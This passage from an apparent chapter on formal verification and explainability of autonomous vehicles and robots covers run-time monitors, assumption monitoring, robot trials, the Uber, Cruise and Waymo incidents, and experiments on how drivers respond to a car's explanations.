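A run-time monitor is a program that checks a running system against its specification. It checks only the run in progress, whereas a model checker searches every run of a model. The monitor therefore needs little computing power, but it can find a fault only after it has occurred.

A run-time monitor gives verdicts while the system is still running, so it needs more than "true" and "false". *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) uses four verdicts: satisfied, violated, satisfied so far and violated so far. For example, the property "the camera image has never been empty" is satisfied so far after three non-empty images, but one empty image violates it permanently. The property "the robot has grasped the target at least once" starts as violated so far,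 and a single grasp satisfies it permanently. When the system shuts down, the provisional verdicts become final.

A tool can turn a temporal-logic formula into such a monitor automatically. For the car at the roadworks, the specification was that whenever the car hands back control, it has shown a reason since it last took over the driving. The monitor needs three states, and each event moves it to the state in the table:

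| Current state | Display shows a reason | Driver takes the wheel | Car takes over again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason shown (satisfied so far) | Reason shown | Violated | No reason shown |
| Reason shown (satisfied so far) | Reason shown | Reason shown | No reason shown |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A quick driver who grabs the wheel before the text appears sends the monitor straight to "Violated".

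Liveness properties are harder to monitor. If the specification requires only that detecting roadworks eventually leads to a demand, the monitor can never report a violation while the car is running, because the demand might still come. Adding a deadline, such as 0.4 seconds after detection, solves this.

Explainability in the logical sense is even harder to monitor, because it depends on other runs that would look the same to the driver, and a monitor observes only one run. A monitor can check the narrower property that the message matches the cause recorded in the car's log. If the display shows "Roadworks ahead", the roadworks rule must have triggered the demand. This check would catch the car with swapped labels, even though that car satisfies the logical definition.

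Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which the parts of a program communicate by sending messages. The tool ROSMonitoring intercepts and checks these messages, either live or later from a log file. In one example from the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues, it checks the distance between a human operator and a robot hanging from the ceiling of a simulated warehouse.

### Monitoring the assumptions

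A monitor for the requirement "the car never hits anything" raises the alarm only when the car hits something, but an assumption behind the car's design may fail earlier. Aniculăesei (2024), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, points out that a system without any fault can become dangerous because its surroundings no longer match what its designers assumed. Monitors for the system's requirements cannot detect this, so she derives separate monitors from the assumptions. In one of her examples, with a mobile service robot, an assumption has already failed while the safety requirement still holds, so the robot can still respond.

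*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) connects run-time monitors to a proof. Engineers write one description of the environment. The description determines which situations the model checker searches, and a monitor generated from the same description then checks whether the real environment matches it.

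One of Ferrando and colleagues' examples is a cruise control written as a BDI agent. It has four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. Without assumptions, the model checker has to try all 16 combinations each time the agent reads its sensors. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. These two assumptions cut the search from 7,378 states to 2,947, and the time from about 12 minutes to four and a half. For a simulated Mars rover, the model checker ran out of memory without assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them.

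Many drivers violate this assumption by accelerating when it is not safe. To show the danger, Ferrando and colleagues changed the agent so that it no longer overrode the driver, so it met its specification only if the assumption held. In a driving simulator, they could then make the car crash by accelerating unsafely. The monitor reported the broken assumption as soon as the unsafe acceleration began, and it took about half a millisecond on average to process each event.

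An alarm means only that the proof no longer applies. It does not stop the car, so something else has to act. One option is a backup controller with its own proof. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes one that keeps a target in a spacecraft's line of sight. Its guarantee also depends on conditions, including limits on outside disturbances and on what the thrusters can do, and the controller has to intervene while recovery is still possible.

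Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that a robot carry a description of its parts and of the limits within which a regulator approved it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the robot can infer that something is wrong. They acknowledge that false values from a sensor that reports on time are harder to detect. Monitors make broken assumptions easier to notice, but they also add some assumptions, because a monitor is itself a program on a physical machine and Fetzer's objection applies to it too.

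### A robot that grasps space debris

Spent rocket stages can stay in orbit for decades. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues studied a robot meant to grasp a stage by its motor nozzle and pull it in. A depth camera records the nozzle as a cloud of points. The robot's program removes the background and noise, finds smooth patches, works out a grip for each, and picks the best. The program was nearly finished before anyone tried to verify it.

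The researchers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English that FRET, a NASA tool, translates into temporal logic. They used Dafny to prove the requirements about image processing and the choice of grip. Monitors covered eight requirements, mostly about physical quantities such as force and distance. The researchers checked three more without formal methods, for example by placing the camera half a metre from the target.

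The proofs concern a Dafny model of the program, but the robot runs Python. The model replaces Python's library functions with simplified versions and calculates with exact numbers where the robot rounds. One requirement forbids an empty cloud of points, and the model meets it by returning the original cloud whenever removing the background would delete every point. The next step then has to look for a grip in a cloud that is all background.

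In simulation, a 500-kilogram spacecraft caught a 9-kilogram rocket stage and met the requirements. The hardware test used two robot arms, one to catch the target and one to move it as if it were weightless. This time the monitors reported two violations:

| Requirement | Simulation | Hardware | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip the target with 180 newtons | Met | 180 newtons is the gripper's maximum, and it did not always reach it | 100–180 newtons |
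| Pull the target 0.3–0.5 metres | Met | The arm's safety mode enforced a shorter pull | 0.2–0.5 metres |

*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a later account of this and other projects, presents the monitors as a way to connect the models with reality. Here they revealed hardware limits that the simulation had left out. In both cases, the researchers changed the requirement rather than the robot. That is reasonable if 100 newtons is enough to hold the target, as their experiments suggested, but it means the robot passed a test they had adjusted to fit it.

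Another weakness of the requirement about pulling is that its formal version contains the numbers 0.3 and 0.5 without units. The paper gives them in metres in its list of requirements and in centimetres in its discussion. This is probably a mistake, but a monitor that compares only numbers cannot detect a mismatch in units.

To test the monitors, the researchers injected one fault, reducing the grip to 40 newtons. The target slipped out of the gripper during the pull, and the force and distance monitors both reported it. The log records the weak grip immediately before the loss of the target, so it explains this failure well. But the researchers chose a fault in a quantity that a monitor was already checking, so the experiment does not show how the monitors would respond to a fault that nobody had thought of.

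### A robot that hands over a table leg

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied one task with model checking, simulation and a physical robot. BERT 2, a humanoid robot in Bristol, hands a person a table leg. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is taking its weight. The researchers set a target of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a laboratory.

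| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Model checking, original model | Over 99.999% |
| Simulation, original version | 80 of 100 |
| Physical robot with volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Simulation, adjusted | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Model checking, adjusted | 88.0% |

The original model was far too optimistic. It assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time, which was a guess, and that the person always cooperated. It also let the robot keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so all three almost always agreed in the end. The model didn't include the possibility that the robot would drop the leg. The simulated robot dropped it in about a fifth of its attempts, which was too pessimistic, since the physical robot dropped it in 3 of 100 separate tests.

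Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and twelve of the 100 attempts failed. The robot dropped the leg twice, did not sense the person's pull seven times, and misjudged the position of the person's hand three times.

Webster and colleagues put these error rates into the model, but the result stayed near 100% because the modelled robot could still try again. It fell to 90.0% when they allowed each sensor only one reading per handover. Adding the dropped legs and a rare software crash brought it to 88.0%:

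0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The researchers fitted both the simulator and the model to the same 100 handovers and did not test either on new ones, so the final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The evidence for the failure to reach the factory target is stronger. If the handovers were independent, 88 successes in 100 would be compatible with a true success rate of roughly 80% to 93%.

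The comparison was most useful where one method found a problem that another missed. The software crash appeared once in 500 simulated runs and never on the physical robot. A fault that rare has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 trials. The physical robot broke its speed limit at the start of 20 of 98 runs, according to the paper's table, although the text gives 78, which is the number that passed. Model checking could not have found this problem, because the model contained no speeds.

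A monitor that relies on the robot's sensors repeats their errors, so a requirement can pass its checks without being met. "If the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object" passed all 446 checks in simulation but failed 10 of 98 with the physical robot. In simulation, the monitor counted the person as ready when the sensors reported it. In the physical trial, the researchers judged readiness themselves, with the help of video.

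The opposite requirement, that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready, held with probability 1 in the model. But the modelled person and all the volunteers were always ready, so neither the proof nor the physical trial covered someone who was not, such as a person who had looked away.

An explanation from the robot would have had the same weakness as the simulated monitor. If a volunteer had asked why it did not let go, it could truthfully have reported "no pull detected" while they were pulling.

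### The Uber crash in Tempe

In a trial, researchers record every attempt and choose the conditions. After an accident, investigators have to work backwards from whatever the vehicle recorded.

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a Volvo test car under the control of Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). This timeline draws on the findings as reported by Bus and Motorcoach News and Smart Cities Dive, and on *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI:

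| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changed its classification of her several times, restarted its tracking each time, and did not predict that she would cross |
| 1.5 | Treated her as a stationary object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent, at about 64 km/h |
| 0.2 | Alerted the operator and began to slow down gradually |

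Uber had programmed the one-second gap before the alert so that the car would not react to false alarms. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber had also disabled emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically.

At 64 km/h, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds and needs about 23 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the car had braked that hard immediately, it would have hit Herzberg at about 16 km/h, but after the one-second pause it had less than 4 metres left.

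The car did not brake promptly once it had recognised the danger, and it did not predict the path of a person in the road. Uber had specified the pause before braking, and the car followed that specification, so a proof that the software met it could have succeeded. The prediction failed because the design did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

A monitor for the assumption "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks" would probably not have raised an alarm, because the system never correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. An alarm for any object ahead that keeps changing its classification might have given the operator a few seconds' warning. It would have helped only if someone had thought of it beforehand and the operator had responded, and video from inside the car shows her looking down towards her phone.

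Investigators could use the car's data to reconstruct what it did in unusual detail, but they had to examine the company to learn why Uber had designed and staffed it this way. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan or separate safety division, and that less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

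Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The claim is plausible, but engineers had revised the software with this crash in mind, so it is weak evidence of how the car would handle another situation nobody had foreseen.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

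Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report of January 2024 includes a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. The car therefore moved to clear the lane, as it was designed to do after a side collision.

The car violated the property that it must not move while a person is underneath it. Even if Cruise had written this property down, the car could have satisfied it only by detecting the woman under it. The rule about clearing the lane was also part of the problem, because it let the car move without first checking that nobody was in the way. A proof that the car always clears the lane after a side collision would have been valid but would not have protected her.

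The records were enough to explain the event, and Cruise employees had video of the dragging by the next day, when they met regulators. According to Quinn Emanuel, they meant to let regulators see the dragging for themselves in the video, but connection problems disrupted it in some of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, also left it out. Quinn Emanuel did not establish that employees had intended to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

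A self-explaining car would not necessarily have done better. The message "Side collision, pulling over" would have matched the program's reasoning but left out the woman under the car. The video was more useful than any such message because it did not depend on what the software had recognised.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's driverless taxis drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an online registry, says the regulator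 acted because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

Unlike the gaps in Tempe and San Francisco, this property was in the traffic laws long before the cars were on the road. It is also easy to write in temporal logic:

G(bus ahead is signalling → the car does not pass it)

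The difficult part is determining whether the bus "is signalling". The car has to recognise flashing lights and a stop arm, possibly from an angle or behind other traffic, and the lights may come on when the car is already beside the bus. A proof about the car's decisions would not cover this recognition, because it takes the car's beliefs as given.

Waymo's data may well show what the cars detected, but the public accounts do not establish why the cars kept going, or that the fix made things worse. Nearly a year passed between the fix and the inquiry, which left more time for incidents, and people who had heard about the problem may have reported more of them. Judging the fix would require knowing how many signalling buses the cars met before and after it, and how often the cars stopped for them.

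### Failures that leave no record

Public records rarely contain such totals. In the handover trial, the researchers could calculate a failure rate because they had recorded all 100 attempts. A register of accidents might have listed the two dropped table legs but left out the ten times the robot did not let go.

Registers also include events in which the automated car did nothing wrong. In one report to NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a human driver in Miami Beach made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo car. Waymo wrote the account and reserves the right to correct it later. The public version omits the exact date and streets. The number of such reports is therefore not a count of dangerous mistakes or near misses.

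Failures of explanation are even less likely to appear. If a car gives a false reason for handing over control and the driver takes the wheel safely, there is no accident to report. The manufacturer would find the error only by checking the message against the car's log.

Accident records also cannot show whether a proof would have prevented an accident. Engineers can replay a car's log and check whether a particular monitor would have raised the alarm. They can also run new software on the old data, though other people on the road might have reacted differently if the car had behaved differently. But a proof would have prevented the Tempe crash only if someone had modelled an environment in which people cross wherever they like and chosen a specification without the one-second pause. Attempting such a proof might have drawn Uber's attention to both issues, or it might equally have led its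 engineers to add assumptions until the proof succeeded.

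## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Accident records rarely show whether people understand a car's explanations, so researchers give people explanations in experiments and measure the effect. Schwammberger's definition of a good explanation requires such evidence.

### Before or after the action

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 people in a driving simulator, in a car that drove itself and never asked them to take over. Each person went on four drives of six to eight minutes, and each drive contained three unexpected events. The car behaved differently on each drive:

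- It explained nothing.
- It explained each action 7 seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- It explained each action within a second of taking it.
- It announced the reason for an action and, 7 seconds later, asked for permission.

After each drive, participants rated their trust in the car, their liking for it and their anxiety. They also filled in the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire covering mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did.

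Participants rated their trust highest when the car explained itself in advance, and the difference from each of the other drives was statistically significant. The type of drive accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust, after allowing for stable differences between people (calculated from the paper's test statistic). But when Du and colleagues averaged the "before" and "after" drives, trust did not differ significantly from the silent drive, so the study does not show that explanations raise trust regardless of timing. Workload and anxiety did not differ significantly either.

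The experiment assigned different events to each type of drive, a weakness that the paper does not discuss. The car explained in advance that it was slowing for an oversized vehicle, but explained only afterwards that it had changed lanes around a truck that had stopped abruptly. The truck may have alarmed people whatever the car said, so some of the effect may come from the events rather than the timing of the explanations.

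Late explanations may still teach people something. In 2018, Moritz Körber and colleagues tested an explanation that came 14 seconds after a car had asked the driver to take over. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the explanation did not change drivers' trust or acceptance. Drivers felt that they understood the system better, but Körber's team did not test whether they did. *Optimal Explanation Generation Using Attention Distribution Model* (Bairy and Fränzle, 2023), however, cites the experiment as showing a better understanding of the situation.

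Matsuo and colleagues tested understanding more directly. Their simulated car could not handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres, and it issued a takeover request 10 seconds before reaching either limit. They divided 45 people aged 22 to 28 into three equal groups. The first heard only "Take over!" The second also heard the cause, as in "Thick fog, take over!" The third heard the cause too and, 5 seconds after switching the automation back on, heard a longer explanation that included the 40-metre limit.

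The car later failed to issue a request when it should have, so drivers had to recognise the limit themselves. Most people in the third group took over unprompted. They had fewer collisions than the other groups and understood the system's limits better. This is a good test because drivers who took over unprompted could not simply have been reacting to a chime. With only 15 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

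Explanations can also improve a takeover without making it faster, so measuring only reaction time can miss their benefits. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a dataset from a simulator experiment with 64 people, compares a basic display with an explanatory one. The explanatory display did not significantly shorten takeover time, but it reduced variation in steering angle by 58% and in sideways speed by 46%. It also raised trust by more than 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect.

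*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 articles, recommends that vehicles explain an action before taking it. This makes sense for a passenger who wants to know what the car is about to do. For a driver who has to take over, evidence from Matsuo and colleagues favours naming the cause of the takeover at once and leaving the details until the driver is no longer busy.

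### Explaining why, and why not

Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, compared four kinds of explanation in an online experiment with 101 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw sequences of drawings of a self-driving car in traffic, with captions explaining its actions. The traffic drove on the right and followed some invented road signs, so that British drivers could not rely entirely on what they already knew.

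Each group received one kind of caption. "What" captions described the car's action, "why" captions gave a reason for it, "why not" captions explained why the car had not done something else, and "what if" captions described the outcome of a possible action. Participants then took a 30-question quiz on new scenes without captions. They had to predict the car's next action, identify who had broken a rule, and choose the statement that best described a situation. They also rated how good the explanations were.

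| Captions | People | Average quiz score (out of 30) | Average rating of the explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |

Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would have given a score of about 7.5. The kind of caption accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores. The "why not" group beat the "what" group by 4.1 points, or about 1.1 standard deviations. The kind of caption mattered most in scenes with emergency vehicles or collisions.

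Omeiza had predicted this result because people often want to know why one thing happened rather than another. But the captions also differed in how much information they gave about traffic rules. For near misses and collisions, the template for "why not" captions included an emphatic statement of the relevant rule. One "what" caption reads "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle", while the corresponding "why not" caption adds that vehicles from a side road must give way. Many quiz questions were about such rules. A fairer comparison would include the same rule in every caption for the same event.

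People preferred "why" captions, but "why not" captions led to better quiz scores. Across all participants, ratings and scores were not significantly correlated.

### Wrong explanations

Omeiza's captions were all correct. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied what happens when they are not. They showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated self-driving car, with explanations in speech and on the dashboard. Each person watched nine scenes, three times each. The driving was identical every time and only the explanation changed:

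- **Correct:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** the car said that it was braking for a cyclist.
- **Wrong action and reason:** the car said that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

| Average rating (0–10) | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
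| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The share of responses in which people preferred to rely on the car rather than take control fell from about 37% to 24% and then to 16%. Confidence in the car's driving was a further 0.45 points lower if the car named an action that would have caused an accident.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people lost confidence in driving that had not changed, but the reaction seems reasonable. A passenger who hears the car call a pedestrian a cyclist has learned something about its perception, and might well worry about the next pedestrian. If the message came from a separate program with no influence on the driving, the worry would be unnecessary, but passengers have no way of knowing that.

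These results apply to errors that people can see. Participants watched the pedestrian cross the road and could compare the wrong explanations with the correct one for the same scene. A driver who can see roadworks would probably rate "Roadworks ahead" just as highly even if the car were handing over control because of an unfastened seat belt.

### Empty explanations and the limits of trust ratings

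An explanation can be persuasive without containing any information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed to a request without a reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is empty, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. When the favour was bigger, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

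In 2019, Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested whether software could have a similar effect. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food and gave real explanations, empty ones or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. This does not prove that the two are equally persuasive, because an experiment with ten people in each group would miss a difference of one standard deviation nearly half the time.

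Later results are mixed. When researchers asked people to guess whether a Eurovision song had come first or last, those who received baseless explanations reported more trust in the AI than those who received none, but they followed its suggestions less often and criticised its performance more. The trust people report on a questionnaire may therefore not match what they do.

Results also depend on how researchers ask about trust. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, people rated the car that asked for permission as less trustworthy than the one that explained itself in advance, but the difference was no longer significant when they ranked the four drives by trust.

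Trust ratings are also a poor measure of understanding. Omeiza measured trust before and after participants saw the captions and found essentially no correlation between the change in trust and the quiz score (0.037, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Trust mostly fell, but some scenes contained collisions, so participants may have understood the car well and concluded that it was less safe than they had thought. The two questionnaires were also worded differently. The first asked whether people "currently have confidence" in self-driving cars, and the second asked whether they had "increased confidence". Someone whose confidence stayed high could agree with the first and disagree with the second, which would look like a loss of trust.

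Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, review evidence that trust also varies with culture, personality, news reports, traffic and a driver's state of mind. They argue that the aim should be well-calibrated trust, which rises when the system performs well and falls when it does not. A higher average trust rating can mean that people now rely on a car that does not deserve their trust.

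To test for calibration, an experiment has to include cases in which the car is wrong. According to *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), most explanations of what a car will do rest on the unstated assumption that it has perceived its surroundings accurately. A driver who hears "Keeping speed, road clear" needs a way to notice when the car has missed a cyclist. For the car at the roadworks, researchers could compare a true reason with a false one, an empty message of the same length and no message. They could ask drivers where the hazard was and record whether they steered correctly. Adding trust ratings would show whether drivers trusted the car more when it was right.

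### Calculating when to explain

Du and colleagues tested only one lead time, 7 seconds, and comparing every possible lead time would require a great many participants. In *Efficiently Explained*, Bairy and Fränzle (2024) try to calculate the best moment for an explanation, using a model of the passenger's attention.

In their example, a car is about to turn left at a green light but stops to let an emergency vehicle through. If the car explains the stop before the passenger has noticed the junction, the passenger may spend effort on the message and then ignore it. If the car waits too long, the passenger will start looking around for the reason, which takes even more effort.

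The model of attention is SEEV, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed for pilots. It has four components: salience (S), or how much new information stands out; effort (Ef), or how hard it is to look at; expectancy (Ex), or how often new information arrives; and value (V), or how useful it is. The probability that someone pays attention to something is:

P(A) = S − Ef + Ex · V

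Bairy and Fränzle treat salience, effort and value as constant because their scene is short and contains only one thing to look at. Expectancy rises by a fixed amount each second, so the passenger becomes steadily more likely to start looking for a reason. The formula does not guarantee a result between 0 and 1, so the engineer has to scale the numbers to keep it in that range.

They then turn the scene into a game against chance, which mathematicians call a Markov decision process. Each second, the car decides whether to explain, and chance decides whether the passenger looks around, with the probability that SEEV gives. The game has three states: the car has not explained, it has explained, or no explanation is needed because the situation has resolved itself or the passenger has already worked it out. Every second adds to the passenger's workload:

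| What happens | Cost |
|---|---|
| The car is silent and the passenger looks for a reason | 0.4 |
| The car is silent and the passenger does not look | 0.2 |
| The car explains | 0.3 |
| The car has already explained | 0.1 |
| No explanation is needed | 0 |

The program finds the better choice for the last second, uses that result to find the better choice for the second before, and continues back to the beginning. If the event is between 5 and 15 seconds away, the car's best strategy is to explain 3 seconds before it. If the event is 16 or more seconds away, the car should explain twice, 2 seconds after the start and 3 seconds before the event.

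The 2023 paper applies the method to a car that detects a hazard before it can tell whether the hazard is a cyclist or a deer. If the event is less than 10 seconds away, the car should wait until it has identified the hazard and explain once. With more time, it should first give a partial explanation and complete it 3 seconds before the event.

The answer of 3 seconds is fragile. On these costs, a second of silence adds at least 0.2, while explaining a second earlier adds only 0.1. The only advantage of waiting is the chance that no explanation will be needed, and neither paper reports the probability it used for this. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose the passenger is not looking around, the car will explain at some point, and p is the chance in each second that the need disappears. With m seconds left, the costs are:

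- explain now: 0.3 + 0.1m
- wait one second, then explain: 0.2 + (1 − p)(0.3 + 0.1(m − 1))

If p is 18%, waiting is slightly better than explaining with 4 seconds left (0.692 against 0.7, where lower is better), but explaining is slightly better with 3 seconds left (0.6 against 0.61). The best time to explain is therefore 3 seconds before the event. If p is 12%, the best time is 6 seconds before. If p is zero, the car should explain immediately.

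Bairy and Fränzle call their costs "educated guesses" and did not test the strategy on people. Their later paper with three other researchers, *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi et al., 2025), reports an experiment in which 17 people with an average age of 44.7 played a computer game in a university shop. The players first practised pressing the arrow key that matched a colour word. They then moved a figure between three lanes to collect coins of a target colour, which appeared as a word for 2 seconds and changed every 11 seconds. They took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond. They rated the mental and time demands as moderate and the physical demand as low on the NASA-TLX.

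This does not validate the 3-second window, although Bairy and colleagues say it does. The 3 seconds in the model are the lead time that minimises a passenger's workload, while the 2.58 seconds are the time people took to respond to a word. The researchers never varied the lead time and measured workload only once, at the end, so they could not tell whether another lead time would have been better. The word "Red" is also an instruction that gives no reason.

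The workload statistics need checking too. The paper reports a correlation of 0.39 as significant (p = 0.017) and a larger correlation of 0.47 as not quite significant (p = 0.094), although both come from the same 17 people. A standard test would give the smaller correlation a p-value of about 0.12.

The calculation is still useful because it shows what experiments need to measure. Researchers could play the same explanation 1, 3, 5 and 7 seconds before an event, measure workload and understanding each time, and replace the guessed values with measured ones. *Optimising Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bairy, 2025) extends the approach to multi-step explanations and to cars with several passengers, which would require more measurements.

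### Finding mode confusion with a model checker

Formal models of people have been more successful in aviation, where they address the simpler question of whether the operator knows what the machine is doing. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes an automated system is in one mode but it is in another. The operator then takes an action that would be right in the first mode and is surprised by the result.

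John Rushby's *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002) compares two state machines, one for an autopilot and one for the pilot's mental model of it. A model checker runs them side by side and searches for a sequence of events after which they no longer match. It automatically found a known problem with the MD-88 airliner. When a pilot sets an altitude, the autopilot begins to level off as the plane approaches it. If the pilot then adjusts the rate of climb, the autopilot cancels the levelling off and the plane can climb past the set altitude.

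The same method works for cars. Suppose a car can both steer and brake by itself, and pressing the accelerator switches off the automatic braking but leaves the steering on. The dashboard shows the same green icon in both cases. The driver believes that the automation is either completely on or completely off. The model checker starts with the car and the driver in agreement:

| Event | Car | Driver's belief | Icon |
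|---|---|---|---|
| Driver switches automation on | Steers and brakes | Steers and brakes | Green |
| Driver presses the accelerator briefly | Steers only | Steers and brakes | Green |

After two events, the driver is relying on brakes that will not act. The engineer could add a second icon, change what the accelerator does or train drivers differently, and then run the model checker again.

A display that showed all of a machine's internal states would be unusable, since there may be hundreds. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, worked out what a display has to show. In plain terms, a display is adequate if a user who knows only what their training covered can always tell which mode the machine is in and which it will enter next, to the extent that the task requires. The green icon fails because the driver needs to know whether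 the car will brake. Two modes that differ only in how the car saves battery power could share an icon.

Matthew Bolton, Ellen Bass and Radu Siminiceanu went on to model users who make mistakes. Their method, described in *Generating Phenotypical Erroneous Human Behavior to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction Using Model Checking* (2012), takes a description of how someone should carry out a task and automatically adds errors, such as skipping or repeating a step, up to a maximum number. Using a model of a radiation therapy machine, they found a potentially dangerous consequence of such an error and changed the design to prevent it.

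The criterion for displays resembles the logical definition of explainability, since both depend on whether the available signals distinguish cases that matter. However, the logical definition assumes an ideal reasoner who knows the complete system, while the analysis of mode confusion can assume a user whose mental model is as simple as "on or off". A proof that such a user is never surprised is therefore more informative about real people than a proof about an ideal reasoner.

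The criterion applies only to people who have that mental model. An engineer might take the model from the user manual, but Matsuo and colleagues cite an experiment in which manuals did not seem to help people decide when to take over. They also cite evidence that drivers forget what they have learned about a system after a few takeovers. Rushby suggested that human-factors experts could supply the mental models, which would mean interviewing and testing real operators. A display can also satisfy the criterion without giving reasons, so a driver may know that the car has stopped braking but not why.

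### From an average person to one driver

When a model includes measurements of people, a proof can depend on an average that describes few of them, such as the 2.58-second average response time in the game experiment. If response times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 second, about a third would be longer than 3 seconds, and a limit of about 4.2 seconds would be needed to cover 95% of them. Real response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so even 4.2 seconds might be too short.

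A proof that assumes the average response time gives no assurance for slower drivers. To prove that a driver will respond by a deadline, the proof can instead assume the slowest plausible response, though no experiment can establish the longest time anyone will ever take. This approach does not work for proving that people understand a message, because some people will misunderstand any message, and a proof that assumes they do will fail.

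The other alternative is a probabilistic guarantee, such as "at least 95% of drivers understand the reason before they take the wheel". To support this, researchers need a random sample of the drivers who will use the car, tested under realistic conditions. They also need to put a cautious lower limit into the proof instead of the average they observed. The table shows how many people would have to take the test, without a single failure, to support different claims with 95% confidence:

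| Claim | People tested, all successful |
|---|---|
| At least 90% of drivers understand | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 |

Even if all 17 people in the game experiment had succeeded, the result would have supported a claimed success rate of only at least about 84%. Any failure increases the number of people needed to support the same claim. The sample also has to be representative, and many of these experiments relied on young people. The average age was 23.6 in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues and 26.9 in the one by Du and colleagues, so their results may not hold for a 75-year-old.

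A guarantee that drivers understand 95% of messages on average can also mean that each driver misunderstands one message in twenty, or that one driver in twenty misunderstands every message. In the second case, the guarantee is worthless to the drivers who need it most. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test each person several times and report each person's results separately.

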